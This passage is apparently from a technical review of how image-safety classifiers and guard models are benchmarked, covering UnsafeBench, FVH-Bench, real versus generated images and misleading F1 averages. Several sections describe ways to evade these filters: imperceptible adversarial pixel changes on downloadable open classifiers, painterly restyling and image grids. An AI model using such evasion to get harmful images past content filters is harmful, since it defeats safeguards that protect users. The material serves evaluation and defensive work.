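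Precision also depends on how many of the test images are unsafe. In UnsafeBench 40% are, so a classifier that flags images at random would have a precision of 40%. On a site where one upload in a thousand is unsafe, the same classifier would have a precision of 0.1%. The benchmark's high share of unsafe images therefore makes precision look better than it will be in use. The near misses have the opposite effect, but the two effects may not cancel out.

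Keyword searches also affect recall. Every unsafe image in the benchmark was found with one of 158 search phrases, most of which describe well-known kinds of harm. These searches are unlikely to find a hate symbol that became popular recently or one that its users disguise on purpose. Recall may well be lower on uploads from people trying to get past the filter than on the benchmark.

### Test images from the training source

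Qu and colleagues used UnsafeBench both to train classifiers and to test them, splitting it at random into 8,109 training images and 2,037 test images. Each keyword contributed about 64 usable images, so a typical test image has around 50 training images from the same searches. A model can do well on the test images by learning what those search results look like.

One classifier trained for UnsafeBench was a set of 11 small networks on top of CLIP, one per category. It had the highest F1 on the benchmark's test images, 0.859, compared with 0.844 for PerspectiveVision, the paper's guard model, and 0.717 for GPT-4V, which was not trained on UnsafeBench. On five outside datasets, including one that several of the same researchers had built earlier, the CLIP networks averaged 0.752, the lowest of the four methods compared. PerspectiveVision averaged 0.836 and GPT-4V 0.830.

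Keeping all the results of a search on the same side of the split would make the test more informative, but the training and test images would still share a source and a group of annotators.

Benchmarks that combine images with text have a related problem. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that guards trained on standard templates for tricking AI models now score near the top on tests built from such templates. A single average can therefore hide that a guard has learned to recognize the templates rather than harmful content.

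### What later models score on UnsafeBench

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 have reused UnsafeBench. Here are their F1 scores, with GPT-4V and the baseline for comparison:

| Model | F1 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVision, 8 billion parameters | 73% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4V | 71.7% | Qu and colleagues |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion | 64.1% | Song and colleagues |
| SafeGuard-VL, 7 billion | 62.4% | Song and colleagues |
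| PolicyShiftGuard, 3 billion | 61.0% | Song and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 61% | Xu and colleagues |
| LlavaGuard, 7 billion | 58.2% | *PGuard* |
| *Every image flagged* | *57%* | *Calculated from the unsafe share* |
| PGuard, best version | 51.6% | *PGuard* |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3 billion | 48.0% | Song and colleagues |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 47.3% | Song and colleagues |
| QwenGuard, 7 billion | 43.6% | Song and colleagues |
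| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 41.7% | Song and colleagues |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7 billion | 38.9% | Song and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 | 32.6% | *PGuard* |
| HiddenDetect | 23.4% | *PGuard* |
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.1% | Song and colleagues |

Six of the nine open models that Song and colleagues tested scored below the baseline. A model can score that low because it flags very few images, which might be preferable in a product where false alarms are especially unwelcome, or because it applies a different policy from the benchmark's. About a third of the benchmark's unsafe images are in the Deception, Political, Health and Spam categories, which most guard models don't cover. A classifier that was perfect on the other seven categories but flagged nothing in those four would have an F1 of only 0.80.

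The two results for Llama Guard 4 differ by 25 points. Meta built the model to check conversations, and its low scores in both papers indicate that it is a poor choice for screening images alone. But if the prompt and other settings can change one model's score that much, differences of five points between papers mean very little.

The smaller version of GuardReasoner-VL reached an F1 of only 48.0% here, which is also surprising because its training images included some from UnsafeBench and it scored 70.9% on its developers' own image test. The share of harmful images and the prompt may both have differed between the two tests, and either can change F1 a lot.

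Calvi and colleagues report that Shieldstral, their guard model with 3 billion parameters, did best of the models they tested on UnsafeBench. They give scores for single benchmarks only in a chart, but Shieldstral's UnsafeBench score must be at least 70%. It averaged 83.8% over three benchmarks, a total of about 251, and it scored below LlavaGuard's 81.4% on LlavaGuard's benchmark and at most 100% on VLGuard, the third one. The researchers kept the test images out of training, but that doesn't rule out training on the other 8,109 images from the same searches.

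In 2024, GPT-4V was well ahead of every open model that hadn't trained on UnsafeBench. At least one small open guard, SafeVision, now matches it, and Shieldstral probably does too. Most of the others remain well behind, although GPT-4V had the easier task of checking each image against a single category's definition.

There is less evidence about the weak categories. Song and colleagues, for example, give only one overall score per model, so their results don't show whether hate detection has improved. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on their own benchmark. The UnsafeBench scores for GPT-4V and GPT-4o are too old to show how a current general model would perform.

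### What to check before trusting a score

- Find out which measure the score uses and which class counts as positive. On UnsafeBench, a classifier that never flags anything has an F1 of 0 if the positive class is "unsafe", 0.75 if it is "safe", and 0.38 if the paper averages the two. *SafeAtlas-VL* reuses a published score only when the task, test split, positive class and definition of F1 are all compatible.
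- Work out what flagging every image would score. This takes only the unsafe share and the formula above.
- Count the unsafe images in the categories that matter. A fifth of UnsafeBench would contain about 32 hateful images, so a measured recall of 70% could easily mean a true recall anywhere from 54% to 86%.
- Ask where the safe images came from. If they are all near misses, ask for a false-positive rate on ordinary pictures as well.
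- Look for images that the researchers removed because annotators or models disagreed about them, and for any link between those models and the one under test.
- Check whether the classifier trained on images from the same source, including through a larger dataset that absorbed them.
- See how the developers ran the competing models, including the prompt, the policy and the threshold. Check that every model saw the same images, too. By the time Calvi and colleagues used LlavaGuard's test set, some of its images were no longer available.

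## Testing on AI-generated and stylised images

Most small dedicated classifiers were trained on photographs and other images from the web. Companies now also run them on the output of image generators, and researchers use them to compare the safety of generators. UnsafeBench can show whether a classifier's scores on other images hold for AI-generated ones, because about half of its images are AI-generated and the same people labelled both halves by the same rules.

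### Real and generated images in UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues calculated F1 separately for the 5,060 real images, which come from the web, and the 5,086 generated ones, which come from the gallery Lexica. These are the results for sexual content, including two open general models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP:

| Classifier | Real | Generated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
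| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |

Training data may explain some of the differences between classifiers' results on real and generated images, but not all of them. NudeNet and LAION's detector were trained on real images and did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained on generated images and did better on them. However, LLaVA improved more than MultiHeaded without any special training on generated images, and the Stable Diffusion filter had the largest drop even though it was built to check generated images.

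GPT-4V's overall F1 is nearly the same for real images (0.712) and generated ones (0.707), but its scores in individual categories differ much more. F1 for hate falls from 0.556 on real images to 0.254 on generated ones, while F1 for political content rises from 0.605 to 0.909.

### Why the two F1 scores aren't directly comparable

Much of that movement has nothing to do with how well GPT-4V handles generated images. If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and k is the number of safe images for each unsafe one, then:

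F1 = 2r / (1 + r + fk)

In the hate category, k is 3.6 for real images and 9.3 for generated ones. If GPT-4V's recall and false-positive rate had matched its overall figures for hate (85.6% and 42.5%) on both real and generated images, its F1 would still have fallen from 0.50 to 0.30. The change in the mix of images therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the observed drop.

The mix varies just as much in other categories. In this table, each cell gives the figure for real images and then for generated ones:

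| Category | Unsafe share | F1 if every image is flagged | GPT-4V | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 22% → 10% | 0.35 → 0.18 | 0.56 → 0.25 | 0.64 → 0.34 |
| Deception | 50% → 18% | 0.67 → 0.30 | 0.83 → 0.42 | 0.76 → 0.38 |
| Spam | 45% → 33% | 0.62 → 0.50 | 0.72 → 0.17 | not covered |
| Violence | 39% → 45% | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 0.71 | 0.69 → 0.61 |
| Shocking | 27% → 72% | 0.42 → 0.84 | 0.72 → 0.88 | 0.63 → 0.84 |
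| Health | 21% → 53% | 0.35 → 0.69 | 0.41 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.62 |
| Political | 41% → 76% | 0.59 → 0.86 | 0.61 → 0.91 | 0.27 → 0.60 |

GPT-4V's F1 rises or falls with the unsafe share in 10 of the benchmark's 11 categories, and Q16's does in eight of the nine it covers. The exception for both is violence, where the unsafe share rises but F1 falls. The violence results are therefore the best evidence that these two classifiers really do worse on generated images.

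GPT-4V's score for spam also fell much further than the mix can explain. Its F1 of 0.17 means it missed at least 70% of the generated spam. One possible reason is that early image generators were bad at lettering, so a fake advertisement may not have been recognisable as one.

The drops in F1 for sexual content also seem to be mostly real. The share of these images that were unsafe fell from 69% to 61%, which alone would lower F1 by one to two and a half points for a classifier with a false-positive rate between 10% and 30%. The Stable Diffusion filter and LAION's detector each lost more than ten points. F1 doesn't show whether they missed more nudity or flagged more harmless pictures. A buyer would want to know which, because lowering the threshold helps only with misses.

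### Paintings and grids

To find out what caused the errors, Qu and colleagues collected sexual images misclassified by the Stable Diffusion filter, LAION's detector and NudeNet, and violent images misclassified by Q16 and GPT-4V. They sorted each group into four clusters by CLIP embedding and looked at the image closest to the centre of each cluster.

The misclassified AI-generated images often showed nudity or fighting in an artistic style, or were grids of four or nine smaller pictures. Looking for recurring features is a reasonable way to find possible causes of errors, but it can't show that either feature causes them. If most of Lexica's pictures look like paintings, most of the misclassified ones will too, even if the style makes no difference.

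For a controlled test, the researchers therefore chose 20 sexual and 20 violent images from the real half that were realistic and correctly classified. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw each one "in the style of oil painting" at six strengths, from 0.1 to 0.6. They also turned each image into grids of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 smaller pictures. After people checked whether the redrawn versions still showed the same thing, 17 originals and their 153 variants remained.

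NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the painting style got stronger and as the grids got finer. This result supports the explanation, but the test is very small. Each classifier was presumably tested only on images of the subject it covers, so if the 17 originals were split about evenly, one image would change a classifier's accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

The test also used only original images that the classifier had got right, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. It didn't include a version with the images redrawn as photographs, which would have been easy to add and would have shown how much of the drop comes from editing alone.

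Classifiers may do badly on grids simply because each picture is too small, rather than because the layout is unfamiliar. A common version of CLIP shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves 56 by 56 for each picture in a 4 × 4 grid. A classifier might miss a small nude figure in an ordinary photograph for the same reason. If size is the problem, cutting a grid into its separate pictures and classifying each one should help, though it would also cause more false alarms.

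Generated images are also easier to attack. Qu and colleagues changed pixels by amounts too small to notice, calculated to push the classifier towards the wrong answer. Under one quick attack, Q16 still correctly classified 50% of the real images it had originally got right, but only 31% of the generated ones. Random noise limited to the same size had almost no effect. A slower attack fooled all five dedicated classifiers almost every time on both kinds of image. These attacks require access to the classifier's internal calculations, which anyone can get for an open model by downloading it.

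### Newer generators

UnsafeBench's generated images come mostly from early versions of one generator. In March 2026, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* tested three classifiers on 400 images sampled from newer generators. Two people labelled the images independently (kappa = 0.786) and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Classifier | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | 59.0% |
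| MultiHeaded | 73.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 89.2% |

With 400 images, the margin of error is about three to five points, so the ranking is clear. The reasons for it are less certain, because the researchers also counted violent, disturbing, hateful and political images as unsafe. The Stable Diffusion filter's low score may come mainly from subjects it was never meant to cover.

Like accuracy, agreement depends on the mix of safe and unsafe images. If 60% of the images had been safe, a filter that never flagged anything would have scored higher than the Stable Diffusion filter. OpenAI's service has no image category for hate or politics but still reached 89.2% agreement, so probably few of these images were unsafe for those reasons alone. A buyer who needs to detect generated hate symbols can't rely on the 89.2% figure.

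### Harmful images that look harmless

Current generators can produce readable text and convincing documents, so their images can be harmful in ways that nudity and gore detectors were not designed to find. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied images that are harmful because of what they help someone do, such as forged records, fake conversations, false notices from an authority, and a cheerful cartoon poster giving dangerous advice about medicines.

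They wrote 669 requests for such images and sent them to 11 generators, which refused only 2.45% of the requests on average. They then tested detectors on 500 images that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones, such as pictures of guides, notices and documents.

| Detector | Input | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | Image | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Image | 5.6% | 5.5% |
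| Llama Guard 4 | Image | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | Image | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Prompt and image | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | Image | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B), general policy | Image | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, general policy | Image | 62.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B), step-by-step method | Image | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, step-by-step method | Image | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images at the same rate, so it did no better than chance on this benchmark. Like Shieldstral, it had received a written policy covering the benchmark's subjects, so a lack of instructions doesn't explain the result. LlavaGuard's own taxonomy has no category for forgery or fraud, which probably accounts for part of its low recall. ImageGuard's figure is provisional because the researchers had to repair its published settings before it would load properly.

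Llama Guard 4 caught almost three times as many harmful images when it received the prompt along with the image. A company that runs an image generator always has the prompt, so it should test its output filter on the prompt and image together, but a site that screens uploads usually has only the image.

The step-by-step method breaks the decision into smaller questions. The benchmark defines five ways an image can help someone cause harm, such as guiding an action or faking evidence. For each one, the model checks whether the relevant content is present, whether it would do real harm and whether the picture supports that use. It also checks for a harmless explanation, such as a clear "specimen" mark on a fake certificate. The image counts as unsafe if all three conditions hold for at least one of the five and there is no harmless explanation. The method averages 1.57 model calls per image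 and raised recall by about 30 points.

The test favours the method, because Zhu and colleagues built the method around the same five functions that they used to write the requests. Even with no false alarms among 200 images, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.5%. The harmless images used to check for false positives all came from one generator, GPT Image 2, and were matched to the harmful ones by format rather than subject. A genuine leaflet about medicine safety would be a harder test than an ordinary office notice.

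### Classifiers as judges of generators

When a classifier scores a generator, its errors become part of the result. If u is the true share of unsafe images, r the classifier's recall and f its false-positive rate, the measured share is:

q = ru + f(1 − u)

Suppose 10% of a generator's images are unsafe, and the classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It will flag 12.5% of the images. A developer then applies a safety method that removes no unsafe images but makes them look more like paintings, which lowers recall to 60% and leaves the false-positive rate unchanged. The classifier now flags 10.5% of the images, so the method appears to have removed about a sixth of the unsafe ones.

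Researchers who know both error rates can correct for them:

u = (q − f) / (r − f)

However, they have to measure r and f on each generator's own output, because using another generator's rates would reintroduce the same mistake.

The choice of judge can also change how individual generators rank. This happened in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, although the overall finding held with both judges. On one set of long prompts, OpenAI's service rated both diffusion models safer than all five generators built on multimodal language models, but MultiHeaded rated one of those five, DeepSeek's Janus, safer than both diffusion models.

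A classifier can also label every image correctly and still give a misleading result. Given 50 prompts from the forum 4chan, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images (meaningless pixels or scraps of text) 80% of the time. The rate was 66% for its faster Turbo version and at most 4.5% for the other five generators. OpenAI's service labelled 99.4% of the damaged images safe. Those labels are reasonable, but they make a generator that misinterprets prompts look safe.

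Leaving out the damaged images can change the ranking. Across all 500 4chan prompts, MultiHeaded flagged 7.6% of the Turbo version's images, a lower share than for any of the five language-model generators. If the damage rate from the smaller sample applies to all the prompts, and damaged images are never flagged, then MultiHeaded flagged about 22% of its intact images, a higher share than for four of the five. The full-size version would still have the lowest rate, at about 6%.

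Some researchers have built their own classifiers because existing ones cover too few kinds of risk. *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, contains 6,432 prompts covering 14 kinds of risk, including copyright and politics. People noted which details made the images from each prompt risky. A small multimodal model then checks each new image for those details, which is a much narrower task than deciding whether the image is unsafe. Its average accuracy was 91.8%, well above the existing detectors. The method needs notes for each prompt, so it can't screen uploads, and it may miss an image that is unsafe in a way the notes don't mention.

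Zhang and colleagues used this judge to compare eight generators and concluded that more capable ones tend to be riskier. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average, with risky images for 92.3% of prompts, compared with 79.0% for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4. However, the team had earlier dropped prompts that failed to produce the intended risky content in Stable Diffusion 3 and another generator, FLUX, so those two were likely to score high whatever judge the team used.

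FVH-Bench reports a similar link between capability and harm. Across its 11 generators, the average score for following the prompt had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the score for how fully the image carried out the harmful request. The same three AI models gave both scores, so some of the correlation could come from their shared biases. However, Zhu and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings of 300 images and found rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.94, which is better support than most papers offer for an automated judge.

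### When the judge is also the teacher

Generated images are even harder to judge with a classifier that was also used to train the generator. Han and Lee trained their control model using a combined score from NudeNet and OpenAI's service, then measured its success with the same score. NudeNet had a weight of 0.4 and OpenAI's service 0.6, and an image counted as unsafe if the total exceeded 0.5.

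With these numbers, even if NudeNet gives an image the maximum score for nudity, it contributes only 0.4, so the image counts as safe unless OpenAI's score is above about 0.17. A violent image with no nudity counts as unsafe only if OpenAI's score is above 0.83. The paper names the OpenAI model as "text-moderation-latest", an older model that accepts only text. This may be a mistake, but if it is correct, more than half of the score can't be based on the image.

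Han and Lee recognised the problem of using the same score for training and evaluation, so they repeated the evaluation with Q16, which wasn't used in training. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary risky prompts, Q16 flagged 43% of images from the original generator, 23% with an existing safety method called SAFREE and 20% with Han and Lee's method. The two methods had tied at 21% on the training score. That the new method did at least as well as SAFREE on Q16 is good evidence that it hadn't merely learned to exploit flaws in the training score.

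However, Q16 is weak at detecting nudity, and a sample labelled by people would have made up for this. The three-point lead over SAFREE also amounts to only about 20 images, because the test used 647 prompts.

### Testing a classifier on a new generator

A company can do a useful test in a few days:

1. Generate images from real user requests and from prompts written to break each rule in the policy. Include photographs, paintings, cartoons, grids and images with a lot of text. Save the images before any filter removes them. Never try to generate sexual images of children, which is a crime in many countries.
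2. Ask at least two people to label every image under the company's policy without seeing the classifier's scores. Give damaged images their own label and report how many there are.
3. Calculate recall and the false-positive rate separately for each category and style. With 250 unsafe images and a recall of about 80%, the margin of error is five points. With 60, it is ten. If the classifier flags none of 300 safe images, the true false-positive rate is probably below 1%.
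4. Run the same prompts through the old generator and label those images too. Compare the two sets of error rates, not the F1 scores.
5. Look at the misses. If they are mostly paintings, add labelled paintings to the training data. If they are mostly documents and posters, try a model that can read text, and give it the prompt as well.
6. Repeat the test whenever the generator changes. If anyone has trained the generator against the classifier, use a different classifier and human labels to judge the result.

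## Testing on datasets collected by others

The real and generated halves of UnsafeBench share a labelling rule and a team of annotators. An external dataset usually has a different rule and different annotators from a classifier's training images, so it is a harder test and its scores are harder to interpret. A low score may come from unfamiliar images or from labels that use a different definition of harm, while a high one may only mean that the dataset contains no safe images.

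For example, Qu and colleagues trained a guard model, PerspectiveVision, on UnsafeBench and tested it on five external datasets. They reported each score separately, so readers can see differences between datasets that don't show up in the averages.

### How PerspectiveVision learned its categories

The team trained the open model LLaVA with LoRA on UnsafeBench's 8,109 training images. Each example had an image, a prompt that listed and defined unsafe categories, and the correct answer (a safety status and a category). If every prompt had listed the same 11 categories in the same order, the model could have learned to ignore the list, so the team randomly removed one to ten irrelevant categories from each prompt and shuffled the rest.

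The team also gave unsafe images a second example with the opposite answer. For a picture of a knife attack, the correct answer is "unsafe" with the category Violence if the prompt lists Violence, Spam and Health, but "safe" if it lists only Spam and Health. Finally, the team added examples of whichever answer was rarer until both were equally common.

In the external tests, the prompt listed all 11 categories and only the safe-or-unsafe verdict counted. The results therefore don't show whether the model learned from the flipped labels to follow a shorter list.

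For comparison, the team trained two sets of classifiers on CLIP embeddings, each with one classifier per category. The paper calls the first method linear probing, although each "probe" is a small network with about 296,000 adjustable numbers. The second is prompt learning, the method behind Q16. It adjusts two short text prompts per category, or roughly 12,000 numbers, so it is much less able to memorise the training images. The team used GPT-4V, which was not trained on UnsafeBench, as a reference.

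### The five external datasets

| Dataset | Images | Contents | Main difference from UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMID | 2,941 photographs | Scenes that people rated for morality | Another idea of harm |
| MultiHeaded | 800 generated images | Sexual, disturbing, violent, hateful and political subjects | New images, similar rule |
| NudeNet | 1,800 | Pornography and hentai | One subject |
| Self-harm | 594 | 544 images of hanging, 50 of scars | One subject |
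| Violent behaviour | 132 | Guns, people holding knives, wall-jumping | One subject, loosely defined |

SMID, the Socio-Moral Image Database, is the dataset Q16 was trained on. Qu and colleagues labeled pictures unsafe if their average moral rating was below 2.5 and safe if it was above 3.5. People can disapprove of a scene that no content policy forbids, such as a beach covered in litter, so SMID's labels can count a classifier as wrong for passing a picture that almost anyone else would label safe.

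The MultiHeaded set comes closest to testing classifiers on new images without also changing the definition of unsafe. Its five subjects all have counterparts in UnsafeBench, including politics, which few other datasets count as unsafe. However, the two datasets aren't fully independent, because several of the same researchers built both.

Each of the other three sets covers a narrow part of one subject. More than nine in ten of the self-harm images show hanging, so the score is weak evidence of how well the classifiers detect cutting or eating disorders. "Self-hanging" was also one of the search terms for UnsafeBench, so the trained models had probably seen similar pictures. In the violent-behaviour set, jumping over a wall counts as violent, though it doesn't clearly fit UnsafeBench's definition of violence.

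### Reading the scores

These are the F1 scores from the preprint:

| Test set | Linear probing | Prompt learning | Fine-tuned LLaVA | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench test | 0.859 | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.717 |
| SMID | 0.365 | 0.623 | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.654 | 0.500 | 0.675 | 0.577 |
| NudeNet | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| Violent behaviour | 0.740 | 0.931 | 0.908 | 0.921 |
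| Reported external average | 0.752 | 0.802 | 0.836 | 0.830 |

Linear probing scored best on UnsafeBench but worst on four of the five external sets, so a buyer who chose by UnsafeBench score would have picked the method that generalised worst. Fine-tuned LLaVA's average score barely dropped on the external sets, but that average combines three scores above 0.9 with much lower ones on SMID and the MultiHeaded set.

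The three high scores come from sets that seem to contain no safe images. The team drew its NudeNet sample only from the pornography and hentai folders, and describes the self-harm and violent-behaviour sets only by their harmful contents. The published version of the paper gives indirect support for this. Qu and colleagues also tested combinations of older classifiers that flag an image if any member does. On these three sets, adding members never lowered F1, as expected if there were no safe images to flag by mistake. On the MultiHeaded set, adding NudeNet to Q16 and the MultiHeaded classifier lowered F1 from 0.713 to 0.684, so some of the new flags must have been false alarms.

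On a dataset with no safe images, precision is always 100%, and a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect F1. The combination of all five older classifiers came close, with an F1 of 0.999 on the NudeNet set and 0.982 on the self-harm set. It scored only 0.607 on UnsafeBench, where flagging every image would score about 0.57.

F1 on such a set is just another way of writing recall:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

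| Method | NudeNet | Self-harm | Violent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 91% | 67% | 59% |
| Prompt learning | 97% | 94% | 87% |
| Fine-tuned LLaVA | 97% | 90% | 83% |
| GPT-4V | 98% | 86% | 85% |

The differences look larger when written this way. Linear probing missed a third of the self-harm images, even though its score of 0.801 sounds respectable. On violent behaviour, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the other three methods are too close to rank.

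Prompt learning does well in this table, possibly because it flags too many images. It did well on datasets that contain only unsafe images, where false alarms are impossible, but had the lowest score of the four on UnsafeBench and the MultiHeaded set, which also contain safe images. A classifier with a low threshold for flagging images would produce the same pattern.

### The two sets with safe images

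SMID and the MultiHeaded set say more about generalisation, because a classifier can lose points on them in both directions. All four methods did much worse there than on UnsafeBench:

| Method | UnsafeBench test | Mean of SMID and MultiHeaded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.859 | 0.510 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned LLaVA | 0.844 | 0.616 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4V | 0.717 | 0.555 | 0.16 |
| Prompt learning | 0.687 | 0.562 | 0.13 |

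GPT-4V's score fell 16 points even though it hadn't been trained on UnsafeBench, so about that much of the other classifiers' drop probably comes from differences between the datasets in labels and in the share of unsafe images. On that assumption, familiarity with UnsafeBench had raised fine-tuned LLaVA's score on it by about 7 points and linear probing's by about 19. Fine-tuned LLaVA still beat GPT-4V on both sets, so some of what it learned in training carries over to unfamiliar data.

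Qu and colleagues credit fine-tuned LLaVA's ten-point lead over GPT-4V on the MultiHeaded set to the many generated images in its training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because prompt learning used the same data and scored below GPT-4V. The published version reports a larger lead on generated images overall, with an F1 of 0.790 against 0.665, but those figures include the generated half of UnsafeBench's own test set.

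Resistance to attack carried over to these datasets better than accuracy did. The team repeated its random and deliberate pixel changes, counting only images that the model being tested had classified correctly before the changes. Fine-tuned LLaVA still classified 95% of the altered UnsafeBench images and 91% of those from the MultiHeaded set correctly, compared with 67% to 73% for the original LLaVA on UnsafeBench.

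The SMID scores are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether Qu and colleagues excluded the 1,267 photographs with middling moral ratings. They say they followed Q16's developers, who left these out, but they give the size of their set as 2,941, which is the whole collection. If they excluded these photographs, flagging every image as unsafe would score 0.73, better than any of the four methods. If they counted them as safe, it would score 0.49, and only linear probing did worse.

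Q16's results suggest that pictures with middling moral ratings stayed in the test set. Q16 was trained on SMID and should find nearly all of its 962 unsafe photographs, yet the combination of Q16 and NudeNet scored only 0.642. A score that low would require about 1,000 false alarms, but only 712 of the photographs have high moral ratings, so some of the false alarms would have to be middling pictures. If this is right, much of the test measures whether a classifier marks morally neutral pictures as safe, which Q16 never learned to do.

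### How the average changes the ranking

A plain mean of the five external scores gives different figures from the reported averages:

| Method | Reported average | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned LLaVA | 0.836 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | 0.830 | 0.789 |
| Prompt learning | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| Linear probing | 0.752 | 0.703 |

Fine-tuned LLaVA stays first and linear probing last, but GPT-4V drops from second place to third. The preprint's "external" average for fine-tuned LLaVA may have included UnsafeBench's own test images, which could explain the difference. The published version describes its overall F1 as an aggregate across all six datasets, including those images. It gives fine-tuned LLaVA an overall score of 0.836 and a separate out-of-distribution score of 0.840.

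Aggregating presumably means pooling the images and calculating one F1. That is equivalent to a weighted average:

pooled F1 = Σ wᵢF1ᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the number of unsafe images in dataset i plus the number of images the classifier flags in it. For fine-tuned LLaVA, the weight is about 3,550 for NudeNet, the easiest set, and 240 for violent behaviour, the smallest, so NudeNet counts about 15 times as much. Pooling makes sense if the mixture resembles the images a product will receive, but nobody chose these dataset sizes with a product in mind.

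The published averages are also inconsistent. A pooled score for all six datasets has to lie between the UnsafeBench score and the pooled score for the other five. For fine-tuned LLaVA, those are 0.844 and 0.840, yet the overall score is 0.836. For the other three methods, the overall and out-of-distribution scores are identical, although their UnsafeBench scores differ from these by 9 to 12 points. The combination of Q16 and NudeNet has an out-of-distribution score of 0.530, lower than its score on any single dataset, which is impossible for any weighted average. At least some of these averages must be mistaken or calculated differently, so the scores for individual datasets are safer to use.

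An average can also hide a category that a filter mostly misses. Google's SafeSearch, a commercial filter, has an overall F1 of 0.689 in the published version. It found nearly all the pornography but, by the recall formula, only about 18% of the violent behaviour, compared with 89% for Microsoft's filter.

### Datasets that are external for only some models

A dataset can be external for one classifier and training data for another. Q16 was trained on SMID, NudeNet on the NudeNet set and MultiHeaded on the MultiHeaded set. The best score on the MultiHeaded set, 0.713, came from a combination that included the classifier trained on it. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models on only one of these datasets may be unfair.

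SMID isn't an external dataset for LlavaGuard either, because Helff and colleagues built their own dataset on it. They added pictures from web searches because SMID has plenty of violence and hate but almost no sexual content. They also relabelled the photographs under their own policy. Testing LlavaGuard on SMID with the original moral ratings would therefore combine familiar images with an unfamiliar labelling rule. A low score would suggest that the change of rule caused the errors, while a high score might partly reflect memorized images.

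To test LlavaGuard on unfamiliar images, Helff and colleagues ran it on five other collections, three of real images and two of generated ones, and asked people to assess its answers. The reviewers agreed with 88% of its safety ratings, 87% of its categories and 81% of its explanations. The agreement on safety ratings is encouragingly close to the model's balanced accuracy of about 91% on its own test set. But people who review a model's answer are more likely to agree with it than people who label the image without seeing the answer. Agreement is also a poor measure of recall if most of the sampled images are harmless.

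### SafeVision and LlavaGuard on single-subject datasets

Xu and colleagues tested SafeVision on six datasets that each cover one kind of unsafe image. At least one classifier in the paper scored exactly zero on each of them. A classifier that never flags anything would get every safe image right, so these datasets almost certainly contain no safe images, and "accuracy" here means recall:

| Dataset | SafeVision | GPT-4o | LlavaGuard |
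|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging | 82% | 72% | 0% |
| Weapons | 99% | 83% | 0% |
| Sexual content | 95% | 93% | 92% |
| Cigarettes | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| Gunmen | 73% | 72% | 13% |
| Violence | 89% | 87% | 21% |
| Mean | 89% | 83% | 36% |

SafeVision came first on all six datasets, but most of its lead over GPT-4o comes from the hanging and weapons datasets. On the other four, its lead averages less than two points. The test favours SafeVision because its training policy counts any picture of a gun or a cigarette as unsafe, and these datasets are labelled the same way. Its higher scores could also come from flagging more images, since none of the six datasets can be used to measure false alarms.

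LlavaGuard caught 91% of the cigarettes and none of the weapons, although its taxonomy puts both in one category. That difference is too large for unfamiliar images to be the main cause. LlavaGuard may have been following its own policy, which allows weapons in legal, safe use, so its failure to flag any weapons is weak evidence that it can't recognise a gun.

The hanging and weapons datasets come from the same two collections on the image-sharing site Roboflow that Qu and colleagues used for self-harm and violent behaviour. The two papers therefore tested some of the same classifiers on largely the same images, with surprisingly different results:

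| Classifier | Hanging or self-harm, Qu and colleagues | Hanging, Xu and colleagues | Violent behaviour, Qu and colleagues | Weapons, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's filter | 89% | 65% | 89% | 0% |
| Q16 (with NudeNet in the first paper) | 96% | 77% | 87% | 67% |

The 50 pictures of scars are too few to explain the gap on self-harm. Xu and colleagues may have used another version of Microsoft's filter, another threshold or only part of each collection. They may also have counted a flag as correct only if it named the right category, and Microsoft's filter has no category for weapons. The same product caught nine in ten images in one paper and none of a similar set in the other, so a buyer who read only one of them would be badly misled. It is worth rerunning a published external test before relying on it.

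### PLACES: harms that participants chose themselves

The datasets described so far start from a researcher's list of harms, but *Going PLACES* let its participants decide what was harmful. It recruited students through universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Each participant wrote a prompt, looked at 12 pictures from several image generators, and submitted any they considered harmful, noting the kind of harm. After filtering, 26,139 pairs of prompts and images remained.

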